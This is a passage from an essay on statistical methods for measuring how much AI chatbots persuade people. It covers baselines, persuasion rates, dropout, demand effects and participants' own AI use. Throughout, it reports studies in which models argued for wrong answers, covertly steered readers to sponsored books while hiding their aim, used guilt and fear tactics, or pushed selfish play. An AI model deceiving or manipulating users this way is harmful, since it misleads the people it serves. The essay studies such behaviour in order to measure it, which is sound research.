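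Dividing by 1 − b turns these figures into persuasion rates of 65% to 100% for the better fund and 46% to 100% for the worse one. These overlap so much that the agent's higher persuasion rate when helping now looks unproven, and a larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't narrow the ranges.

Splitting people by how much they invested narrows the range of possible persuasion rates. Among those who invested 66 units or less, the chatbot can have moved at most 28% to the worse fund, because only 28% would have chosen the better one on their own. Among the others, it can have moved at most 52%, because only 52% ended up with the worse fund. Weighting the two groups by their numbers in the whole experiment gives a persuasion rate of 45% to 67% for the worse fund and 63% to 100% for the better one. These ranges barely overlap, so apart from sampling error, the chatbot probably persuaded a larger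 share of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other fund when it promoted the better one. Researchers can split people by any trait recorded before the conversation, and the best traits for this predict what people would choose on their own.

Bounds can be informative even without an experiment. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) studied televised election debates using assumptions about the direction of effects, and found that even the upper bounds on the debates' persuasive effects were modest.

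### The same disagreement in a quiz

A quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern. Participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions included trivia, trick questions and forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise. One group of 180 people worked alone, providing a silent baseline for the answers, though nobody had to give reasons. Another 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and 354 with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

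People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when Claude was meant to argue for the right answer, and 45.7% of the time when it was meant to argue for a wrong one. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so the nearly twofold difference between those rates overstates how much better Claude was at helping than at misleading.

| Measure | Claude arguing for the right answer | Claude arguing for the wrong answer |
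|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate for that answer | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Share giving that answer | 82.4% | 44.9% |
| Influence, in percentage points | +12.2 | +15.1 |
| Persuasion rate | 41% | 22% |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The table uses the accuracy of people's answers, because the solo group had no persuader to agree with. The 82.4% is lower than the 88.6% probably because of the forecasts, where Claude argued for its best guess, which could be wrong.

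As with the funds, misleading has the larger influence in percentage points, helping has the higher persuasion rate, and the odds ratios are close. The 3-point gap between the influences is again too small to interpret, because uncertainty about the solo group's score alone gives the gap a standard error of at least 2.7 points. The human persuaders had an influence of 7.8 points in each direction, which corresponds to persuasion rates of 26% for right answers and 11% for wrong ones.

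A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 instead of the earlier model, and some different questions. People working alone got 75.3% right. The model raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when it was deceptive. The persuasion rate was still higher for helping (34%) than for misleading (23%), but the odds ratio was now higher for misleading (2.2) than for helping (1.7).

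Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline near 70% leaves less room for improvement than for harm, and suggest choosing questions that people get right about half the time. The choice of measure would then no longer matter, because every measure gives the same winner when both options have a baseline rate of 50%. But each question should be near 50%, not just the average, because a mix of easy questions and ones that nearly everyone gets wrong could also average 50%, and the problem would then return within each kind.

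The length of the quiz also affects the measured influence. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow Claude towards wrong answers. A shorter quiz would probably have made Claude look more persuasive.

### What to report

A reader who has the number of people in each condition and the number who chose the target option can calculate any of these measures. A reader who has only an odds ratio or a persuasion rate can't work backwards to the baseline rate. The counts should therefore come first, with a separate statement for each target option. For the neutral chatbot promoting the better fund, a full statement would be:

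In the silent baseline, 191 of 300 people (63.7%) chose the target option, compared with 280 of 321 (87.2%) in the agent condition. The agent's influence was +23.6 percentage points (95% interval 17.0 to 30.1), and the odds ratio was 3.9 (2.6 to 5.8). Assuming the agent put nobody off the target option, the persuasion rate, or the share it persuaded among people who would not otherwise have chosen that option, was 65% (51% to 75%). Without that assumption, the agent moved between 23.6% and 36.3% of everyone towards the target option, before allowing for sampling error. The researchers ran the two conditions at different times, and everyone in the agent condition sent at least one message.

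## Comparing strategies when people already lean one way

Researchers sometimes assume that they need a silent baseline to find out which of two strategies works better. If both strategies promote the same option to randomly assigned people, they don't. Suppose an agent recommends Account B to two groups, giving evidence to one and telling the other an emotional story. Afterwards, 60% of the evidence group and 55% of the story group choose B. Some people in each group would have chosen B anyway, but that share is the same on average in both, so it cancels:

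(60 − baseline rate) − (55 − baseline rate) = 60 − 55 = 5

A bank that only has to choose between the two pitches can therefore skip the silent group and assign everyone to a pitch. It will need the extra people, because an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires about 1,500 people per pitch.

Researchers still need the baseline rate to tell whether either pitch works, or to say that one is "twice as effective" as the other.

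| Baseline rate for B | Influence of evidence | Influence of the story | Evidence compared with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +40 | +35 | 1.14 times the influence |
| 50% | +10 | +5 | Twice the influence |
| 57% | +3 | −2 | Evidence works and the story backfires |
| 65% | −5 | −10 | Both backfire |

The gap is 5 points in every row. Persuasion rates would give the same ratios, since they divide both influences by the same number.

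### Three times as effective as a fundraiser

In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people by text to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. The abstract uses the ratio of these increases, describing AI as more than three times as effective.

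The 14.7p gap is well established. It comes from comparing 1,528 people with 1,019 others, and its 95% interval runs from 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is less certain because it also depends on the 341 people in the control group. The canvassers' effect could have been as small as 1.5p or as large as 11.6p, and the published intervals imply that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 11.

The ratio also depends on the type of control. If people left in silence would have given 3p less than people who had the neutral chat, the effects measured against silence would be 24.3p and 9.6p. Their ratio would be 2.5, but the gap between them would still be 14.7p.

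### Different pitches for different options

Comparisons between strategies are misleading when each strategy is used for a different option or topic. Suppose the agent uses evidence to promote Account B and stories to promote Account A. After the evidence, 50% of people choose B, and after the story, 75% choose A, so stories look better. But when the agent says nothing, 30% choose B and 70% choose A. The evidence therefore raised B's share by 20 points, while the story raised A's by only 5. This still doesn't show that evidence is the better strategy, because B may be easier to argue for.

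The remedy is to cross every strategy with every option and measure a baseline rate for each option. With two strategies and two accounts, that means four randomly assigned groups plus a silent one:

| | Promoting A (baseline 70%) | Promoting B (baseline 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 82% (+12) | 50% (+20) |
| Story | 75% (+5) | 42% (+12) |

Both strategies in a column share the same baseline, so the difference between them doesn't depend on it, and evidence does better by 7 or 8 points. Comparing the two accounts does require subtracting each one's baseline rate, which shows that both strategies moved more people towards B than towards A.

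The expert-persuader study avoided this problem in its earlier experiments, which measured attitudes to UK policies. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Everyone else, including the AI, then argued for the same ten positions. If the debaters had kept the best topics for themselves, nobody could have separated their skill from their choice of topic. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 0-to-100 scale.

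In the second of two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paired each of eight strategies with each of eight real petitions, on causes ranging from protecting trees to opposing facial recognition. They collected 9,950 responses from UK adults. About 1,000 people encountered each strategy, and about 2,000 in a control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition with their real name and email address.

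All eight strategies increased signing. Giving people facts about the issue had the smallest effect, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Leading people through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and helping them plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. The largest effect, 23.7 points, came from describing the other seven strategies to the model and letting it combine them freely. Each strategy was tested on a similar mix of petitions, so a popular petition couldn't inflate one strategy's result.

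The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies doesn't depend on the control group, but it probably overstates the true spread because it compares the highest and lowest of eight results. If all the strategies had been equally good, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 4 points. A test across all eight shows that they differ (p = 0.002), but the experiment can't distinguish strategies with results as close as 20.6 and 21.2.

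### Too little room to move

Even when two strategies are tested on the same option with randomly assigned participants, the difference between a good strategy and a mediocre one can be hard to detect if most people would choose the option anyway. Suppose evidence persuades half of the people who wouldn't otherwise choose the option, and a story persuades a quarter of them. If 20% choose the option when the agent says nothing, the final shares are 60% with evidence and 40% with a story. If 90% choose it when the agent says nothing, the final shares are 95% and 92.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2.5, although each strategy persuades the same fraction of the remaining people as before. An experiment that needed fewer than 100 people per strategy to detect the first gap would need nearly 1,500 per strategy to detect the second.

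Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same problem at the other end, as when an agent tries to talk people out of an option that hardly anyone wants. A small silent pilot will reveal either problem in advance, so the researcher can pick options with baseline rates nearer the middle.

Ratings have ceilings too. In the expert-persuader study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The paper notes that people who already agreed may have had less room to change. If the two groups had started at 30 and 70 out of 100, AI's advantage would have been about 12% of the remaining distance to 100 in both groups.

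With either-or choices, ceilings and floors can even make random changes look like a consistent effect. Suppose that in the silent condition, 95% of people who lean towards cooperating with a stranger cooperate, as do 5% of those who lean against it. If talking to an AI makes a random tenth of each group switch to the opposite choice, the shares cooperating become 86% and 14%. The AI seems to have drawn the groups together, although the switches were random. Most people in each group started with the choice they leaned towards, so more people switched away from that choice than to it.

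Three of the 30 tasks in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had this form, including one about cooperating with a stranger. The researchers repeated their analysis, replacing these three choices with how certain people were about them, since certainty can move in either direction. The ordinary chatbot's estimated effect on the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.13. The paper concludes that ceilings don't explain why the chatbot narrowed the gap, but they may have made the narrowing look larger. The smaller estimate could also mean that certainty is harder to shift than a choice.

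### Letting the agent choose the strategy

A conversational agent can find out what someone thinks before deciding how to persuade them. Suppose it flatters 100 people who already like Account B and gives evidence to 100 who doubt it. If the agent had stayed silent, 90 of the first group and 20 of the second would have chosen B. After the conversations, 92 and 45 do, so flattery added 2 people and evidence added 25. A researcher who read only the transcripts would find that flattery succeeded about twice as often as evidence.

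To fix this, the researcher has to assign the strategy at random before the conversation starts, so that each strategy is used on the same mix of people. A single silent baseline for the whole experiment wouldn't solve the problem, because its average of 55% would make using evidence look harmful.

This is why the link between manipulative tactics and success is hard to interpret in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants tended to change less in the direction the model was promoting when it appealed to guilt or fear, and tended to change their beliefs more when it maligned a group of people or made participants doubt their surroundings. Guilt may put people off, or the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model was instructed to use such tactics, but left the choice of tactics in each conversation to the model.

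Arguments have the same problem. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the person's leaning. People who heard mostly arguments for generosity had therefore often planned to be generous already, so comparing their choices with other people's would partly measure those plans. Participants also influenced what the chatbot discussed, so the researchers tested its tendency without their input, using its replies to 60 fixed opening messages, one for each leaning in each task. The difference was still 23 points.

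Researchers who want to test an agent's ability to adapt should randomise whether it is allowed to, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their combined strategy. The strategy's effect of 23.7 points is a fair estimate of what happens when the model can choose among all the techniques. It doesn't show which techniques produced the effect, since the model may have used different ones with different people.

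### Counting only converts

Measuring persuasion only among people who began by opposing the target option can favour strategies that alienate supporters. Researchers may be drawn to this measure because agreement from anyone else is less impressive.

Suppose 60 of every 100 people support an option and 40 oppose it, and that nobody would change their mind in silence. Evidence wins over 20% of the opponents and loses no supporters, so support rises to 68. High-pressure selling wins over 30% of the opponents but drives away 20% of the supporters. It gains 12 people and loses 12, so its overall influence on support is zero. Counting only the people won over would make pressure look 50% more effective than evidence.

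Researchers can fix this by asking for people's views before the conversation and reporting results separately for supporters and opponents, comparing each group with silent participants who started with the same view. Akbulut and colleagues did part of this by reporting flipped and strengthened beliefs separately, but they compared both with results from participants who read cards.

Results for opponents alone can still be informative. In the expert-persuader study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The researchers recorded people's views before randomly assigning them a persuader, so AI's overall lead of about 16 points among opponents is good evidence that it converted more of them. We would again need a baseline to say that AI was twice as good as the weakest humans. If 10% of opponents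 would have changed sides after a neutral chat, AI's influence was 38 points and the weakest humans' was 14, which makes AI 2.7 times as good.

In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. They also found that ceilings on the attitude scale didn't explain this pattern. A study that counted only converts would therefore have missed many of the people the AI got to sign.

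One possible explanation is that a person who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale of support has changed their view a lot but still won't sign, whereas someone already at 6 may only need encouragement. That would also help explain why giving facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Researchers comparing strategies therefore have to decide in advance whether the goal is to change minds or to get people who already agree to act.

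### Picking the target at random

If people's existing tastes distort a comparison, the researcher can pick the target option at random, so that it is unrelated to those tastes. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", usually without telling them.

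Without any promotion, 20% of people should choose a sponsored book, however strong their preferences. Suppose the chatbot finds five books, and someone would choose them with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Each book has a one-in-five chance of being the sponsored one, so the chance of choosing a sponsored book is

(60% + 20% + 10% + 5% + 5%) ÷ 5 = 20%

The answer is the same for any other set of probabilities, because they always add up to 100%. The researchers therefore knew the baseline rate without running a silent group.

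| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Difference from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed first | 22.4% | +2.4 |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | +6.8 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | +41.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | +35.5 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | +20.7 |

The result for the search engine is statistically indistinguishable from 20%. Salvi and colleagues say that persuasion "nearly triples" the rate for search placement, which is true of the raw shares (61.2 ÷ 22.4 = 2.7). Measured from 20%, the ratio is 17, which is almost meaningless because the influence of search placement could easily be zero. The difference between persuasion and search placement, 39 points in favor of persuasion, avoids this problem.

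The concealed version led to two-thirds as many sponsored choices as open persuasion, but it had only half the influence once the baseline rate is subtracted. However, fewer people said afterwards that they had perceived any bias, at 15% compared with 22% when the chatbot persuaded openly without labels.

Those two versions ran about two weeks apart with different recruits. The baseline rate was 20% both times, so a difference in the recruits' taste in books can't explain why concealment was less effective, but a difference in how easily they were persuaded could. The concealed and labelled versions ran side by side with random assignment, so comparing them avoids this problem. The concealed version did 15 points worse than the labelled one.

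Choosing the target at random also requires fewer participants, because the baseline rate is known to be 20% and doesn't have to be measured with a silent group. With about 400 people, the concealed version's influence was 20.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Adding a silent group of 400 and using its rate as the baseline would have widened the margin to about 6 points.

The method also works with two options. Suppose 70% of people prefer Account A and a coin toss decides which account the agent is assigned to promote. If the agent stays silent, we would expect 50% of people to choose the assigned account, the average of 70% and 30%. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, an average of 76.4% chose the fund the neutral chatbot promoted, so its average influence was 26.4 percentage points above the 50% baseline.

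### What a random target leaves out

The 20% baseline rate is an average over all the books. The rate for a particular novel may be higher or lower, so a publisher can't use the average to work out how much the chatbot would change the number of people who choose that novel. The chatbot has much more room to increase that number for an obscure book than for one that many people already love.

A random target also misses any influence that affects sponsored and unsponsored books equally. If talking to the chatbot made everyone choose bestsellers instead of poetry, 20% would still choose a sponsored book. Detecting that change, or a change in people's reasons for choosing, would require a group that chose without the chatbot. The lottery gives only the expected number of sponsored choices, not the reasons people would have given for them.

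For some decisions, researchers should not randomly choose which side the agent argues. A researcher studying whether an agent can get people to take a vaccine, for example, could not ethically have it argue against vaccination half the time.

Randomising the target doesn't randomise the tactics either. Salvi and colleagues identified 11 tactics in the transcripts and tested which were associated with success. The strongest predictor was attaching more warnings and caveats to the unsponsored books than to the sponsored ones. The researchers point out that the model chose its tactics in response to each conversation, so these are associations, not effects. For example, readers with no firm preferences might have given the model more openings to criticise other books and also been easier to steer. Lavish praise for the sponsored books didn't predict success, but few conversations lacked it,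 which limited the comparison. A follow-up could forbid the model from criticising other books in conversations with a random half of participants.

Researchers can also weaken existing preferences by inventing the decision. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) placed 407 people in a fictional scenario they had no prior knowledge of or opinions about, then varied how warm an AI assistant was and how far it tailored its advice. Even then, people may prefer the first option or the one with the nicer name, so an experiment with invented options still needs a silent group or a random target.

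### Is selfishness easier to promote?

People's initial leanings matter when an experiment compares persuasion in opposite directions. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played a game about preventing a flood, usually in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to give to a common fund. If the group gave an average of at least 6 each, everyone kept their remaining tokens, which were worth money. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost them.

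Control groups played without an AI. In other groups, players pledged an amount, talked to an AI for at least 30 seconds and then made their final decision. The AI encouraged either larger or smaller contributions. In the personalised versions, it also used the player's answers to a test of how they liked to divide money between themselves and others.

| Condition | Average contribution | Change from control | Rounds won, out of 5 | Change from control |
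|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | – | 3.75 | – |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | +0.32 | 4.29 | +0.54 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | +0.27 | 4.20 | +0.45 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | −0.68 | 2.54 | −1.21 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | −0.89 | 2.04 | −1.71 |

On average across the two versions of each AI, the selfish AI changed contributions 2.7 times as much as the cooperative AI. The cooperative AI's effect also faded after the early rounds, while the selfish AI's effect lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

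The difference in size could largely reflect where people started. Control players gave 6.30 tokens on average, so contributions could rise by 3.70 but fall by 6.30. The cooperative AI raised contributions by about 8% of the room available above that average, and the selfish AI lowered them by about 12% of the room below it. Measured this way, the selfish AI's effect was 1.6 times as large as the cooperative AI's, rather than 2.7 times. The practical ceiling was probably also lower than 10. Once a group averages 6, further contributions only protect it against someone else giving less, so the cooperative AI was asking people to give more than they needed to.

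The difference disappears for rounds won. Control groups won an average of 3.75 of their five rounds, so an AI could add at most 1.25 wins or take away at most 3.75. Both kinds of AI produced about 40% of the change possible in their direction.

Among players whose test answers favoured sharing, only the selfish AI produced contributions that differed from the control group's. Among those who favoured themselves, the personalised cooperative AI raised contributions significantly, and the selfish AI had no significant effect. We would expect this if each AI mainly influenced people who had room to move in its direction. But a significant result in one group and not in the other is weak evidence that the AIs affected the two groups differently.

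The two AIs also requested changes of different sizes. The selfish AI typically suggested giving 2 or 3 fewer tokens, while the cooperative AI suggested giving 1 more. Relative to the size of the request, they were about equally effective, each changing contributions by roughly 0.3 tokens per token of suggested change.

The selfish AI's longer-lasting effect is harder to explain by starting points. Everyone in a group talked to the same kind of AI and saw the group's total after each round, so one round of low contributions could have made people less willing to give in the next. The lasting effect would then be partly a reaction to other players. The study also had only about 50 games in each condition, so it provides less information than 1,283 independent players would.

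In a fairer test, researchers would set the target so that silent groups give about 5 tokens and succeed about half the time, and both AIs would ask for a change of one token. Researchers would also ask the control group for an initial pledge, so that they could compare people who began at the same level. Only the first-round pledge would work, because by the second round players have already talked to the AI.

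## Running the silent condition and spotting when it has failed

A silent condition looks easy to run, because participants only read a page, choose and give their reasons. But if the baseline rate is wrong by 10 points, the estimate of influence is wrong by 10 points too. The work goes in this order:

1. Preregister the experiment, which means filing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should fix the wording of the decision, the target option, the measure of influence, the size of each group and the rules for excluding people.
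2. Set the sample sizes from the smallest influence that would matter.
3. Open all the conditions at the same time, and have the software assign each person at random after the pages that everyone sees.
4. Run the experiment without changing the model, its instructions or the recruitment advert partway through.
5. Before comparing any choices, check who left, how long people took and whether they had outside help.
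6. Analyse everyone in the group the software put them in, including people who barely spoke to the agent.

### How many people to recruit

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an influence of a given size. For 80% power and the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (p − b)²

where b is the baseline rate and p is the share the researcher expects to choose the target option with the agent. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. A rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the influence roughly quadruples the number. These are people who finish. If 30% are likely to leave, the researcher has to recruit 550 to end up with 385.

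Several strategies can share one silent group. That group should then be larger than each strategy group, because adding a person to it improves every strategy's comparison with silence, not just one. The standard rule is to make it √k times as large as each strategy group, where k is the number of strategies.

With four strategies, the silent group should be twice as large as each of the others. A study with 1,200 people would then have 200 for each strategy and 400 in the silent group, instead of 240 in each of the five groups. With shares near 50%, this reduces the standard error of each strategy's influence from 4.6 points to 4.3. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% for every strategy takes about 1,740 people with the larger silent group (290 per strategy and 580 in silence) and 1,925 with equal groups.

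The comparison between strategies becomes less precise, with its standard error rising from 4.6 points to 5.0. Running four tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by four corrects for this but requires about 40% more people.

The square-root rule assumes that all the strategies start together. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, found that the rule is generally no longer the best when a second treatment joins a medical trial late. If the second treatment joins after half the patients have enrolled, the best design is in effect two separate trials, one after the other, each with its own control group of equal size.

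### A silent group from another day

Suppose a researcher runs the silent group in March, and 30% of people choose Account B, which locks in 5% interest for a year. In April, newspapers report that interest rates are about to fall. This makes a fixed rate more attractive, so 40% would now choose B with the agent silent. In May, 60% of people who talk to the agent choose B. The agent's true influence is 20 percentage points, but comparing the May result with the March group gives 30.

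Recruiting the silent group from a different source, such as a cheaper survey panel, can cause the same error. The signs are different dates, or groups that differ in age, income or experience by more than chance would explain. Statistical adjustment can help with differences in participants' characteristics. In the fund-choice experiment, whose conditions ran in sequence, Greubel and colleagues found that this adjustment changed the neutral chatbot's two effects by only 2 points and 1 point. But adjusting for age or income will not correct for the April headlines, because the same people would now choose differently.

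The remedy is to recruit everyone through a single advert and link and have the software assign them to conditions. If the agent can handle only a few conversations at once, slowing recruitment for every condition is better than running the conditions one after another. If the conditions have already been run at different times, a smaller experiment that runs both at once will be more informative than further analysis of the old data.

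### People who leave the chat

Talking to an agent takes longer than choosing in silence, and more can go wrong, so more people tend to drop out of the agent condition. This creates a false effect if the people who drop out would have chosen differently from those who stay.

Suppose the agent has no influence. In each group of 1,000 people, 300 want Account B whatever happens, and 100 leave for unrelated reasons, including 30 who want B. In the chat group, another 180 leave because they have already settled on Account A and see no point in discussing it.

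| | Silent group | Chat group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left before choosing | 100 | 280 |
| Finished | 900 | 720 |
| Chose Account B | 270 | 270 |
| Share of finishers choosing B | 30% | 37.5% |

The agent seems to have raised B's share by 7.5 points, and a significance test would give p = 0.002.

The researcher can't know what the missing people would have chosen, but can calculate how much their choices could change the result. The most cautious method is to assume the most extreme answers in each direction. If everyone who left the chat would have chosen A and everyone who left the silent group would have chosen B, then B's share is 27% in the chat group and 37% in the silent group, an influence of −10 points. The opposite assumption gives 55% and 27%, an influence of +28 points.

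Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are usually narrower. They assume that anyone who would finish the chat would also finish the silent task. The 180 extra finishers in the silent group then represent people who would have left the chat. Nobody can tell which 180 they are, so the researcher calculates the baseline rate twice. Removing 180 people who chose A raises it to 37.5%, while removing 180 who chose B instead lowers it to 12.5%. The influence on people who would finish whichever task they were given is therefore between 0 and +25 points, a range that includes the true value of zero.

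In published studies the gap in dropout is often much smaller. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested AI conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, lost 5.1% of its main chat condition and 2.4% of its control group in one experiment. For an either-or choice, a gap of that size would leave the Lee bounds about 3 points apart. That difference hardly matters if the measured influence is 40 points, but it could account for all of a 2-point influence. Eight of that experiment's 26 dropouts left after a technical failure kept them from receiving any messages from the AI. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), final answers were missing for 1.4% to 2.0% of people who talked to an AI and 0.25% of the placebo group.

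Researchers often test whether dropout differs between conditions and check no further if the result isn't significant. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice, lost 254 of 870 participants. The test gave p = 0.064, and the paper concludes that dropout was largely random, partly because 107 of those people never opened the web application. Technical trouble is a plausible explanation, but with 29% of the sample missing, a result that narrowly misses significance can't show that the groups lost similar people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) had the same p-value for one of its groups, but it repeated the analysis without that group and got nearly the same result, which is more reassuring than the test.

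The best remedy is to lose people before random assignment, when their leaving can't make the groups differ. Researchers can tell everyone at the start that the study may include a three-minute chat and have everyone test the chat window. People who abandon the chat should still reach the page that asks for their choice, and the analysis should count them in the chat group. If the design includes a first answer, researchers can also check whether the people who left had different preferences from those who stayed.

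### Participants with their own chatbot

Someone in the silent group can open another tab and ask a chatbot which account to choose. Suppose 8% do, the chatbot always recommends B, and they all follow its advice. If 30% of the others choose B, the baseline rate becomes

0.92 × 30% + 8% = 35.6%

and the measured influence of an agent that gets 70% of people to choose B falls from 40 points to about 34. If 84% of the silent group did this, the baseline rate would be 89%, and the agent would seem to drive people away from the account it promotes.

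Both percentages come from Xu and Malkin (2026). *A Penny for Your Prompts* measured people using AI to write answers rather than asking it what to choose. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones on two paid survey sites. On Prolific, 4 of 50 participants showed signs of using AI, compared with 41 of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the difference between the sites is too large to be chance.

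Pasting was the clearest sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. Flagged participants tended to take longer than the rest, so speed didn't help identify them. Odd questions worked better. For example, 41% of flagged participants wrote more than one word when asked for the shape of a red ball, compared with 6% of the others.

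AI-written answers are a particular problem when comparing reasons. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle personal data, flagged answers typically covered four themes, while other answers covered one. If the silent group gave many AI-written answers, its participants would seem to have thought of interest, access and self-control unaided, and the agent would seem to have added nothing.

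There is less evidence on countermeasures. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, they flagged none of them, compared with four in the earlier group, but the difference could be chance. They blocked copying and pasting only on Mechanical Turk, where at least 27% of people may still have used AI and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to ask people not to use AI, ask at the end whether they did, record pasting without blocking it, and avoid Mechanical Turk. Recording pasting won't catch someone who asks an AI on their phone which account is better and then clicks a button. Asking at the end might, if researchers promise that the answer won't affect payment. The question is weak on its own, since all four people flagged on Prolific denied using AI.

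AI agents that control a web browser can complete a whole survey for someone. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran their survey 270 times with three of these agents. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, and Perplexity's agent did so in 21. When the survey opened with a request for human answers, those numbers fell to 0 and 7. When asked, the agents disclosed using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Adding the request and the question takes almost no effort, though both may work less well with newer agents or when people tell an agent to lie.

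Whether control participants' use of outside AI is a fault depends on the research question. A bank that wants to know what its chatbot adds to customers' ordinary lives might let the control group consult whatever they like, including other chatbots, which makes the control useful for that question but no longer a silent baseline.

### Answering to please

Someone who has just heard a chatbot praise Account B may guess that the researcher wants people to choose it, and choose it for that reason. Social scientists call this a demand effect. People in the silent group get no such hint, so random assignment doesn't remove the problem.

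Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. On average, this didn't change the results. Paying participants to answer as the researchers expected changed the results only in some cases.

An awkward explanation for this result is that many participants didn't take in what they read. Gaurav Sood points out in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) that telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could identify it by 25 percentage points at most, and usually by less than 10 in the samples from one survey company. People who miss the hypothesis can't change their answers to please the researcher, so ordinary surveys may still be fairly safe. But a participant who has spent several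 minutes with an agent pushing one account has had a much better chance to notice the hypothesis.

A newer experiment tested the effect of disclosing an AI persuader's aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that received no warning, and by 13.1 in a group that saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* likewise found that warnings reduced AI persuasion by about 46%.

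If these people had been trying to please the chatbot or the campaign behind it, knowing the aim should have made them move further. They moved less, which suggests that participants who see through an ordinary persuasion experiment will make the agent look weaker than it is. However, people who read that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose might well conclude that the researchers want them to resist, so the smaller shift could itself be a demand effect.

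Researchers can measure how much such pressure could shift choices by creating it deliberately, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In the savings experiment, some people in each condition would read that the researchers expect them to choose B, and others that the researchers expect them to choose A. Suppose the silent group's share then ranges from 28% to 33%, and the agent group's from 66% to 73%. If any pressure in the ordinary experiment is weaker than the pressure these messages create, the agent's influence apart from any such pressure is between 33 points (66 − 33) and 45 points (73 − 28).

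Most experiments won't need this. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that demand effects are limited and that good design is normally enough. For a silent baseline, that mostly means describing the study as one about savings decisions, making the choice count for real money, and asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

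### Less time to think

A minimum time on the page doesn't ensure that people spend equal time in each condition. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), everyone had to stay for at least 30 seconds. The control group's unrelated video lasted exactly that long, while people talking to the chatbot could continue for up to 500 seconds. The extra time may have made people reconsider the issue, whatever the chatbot told them.

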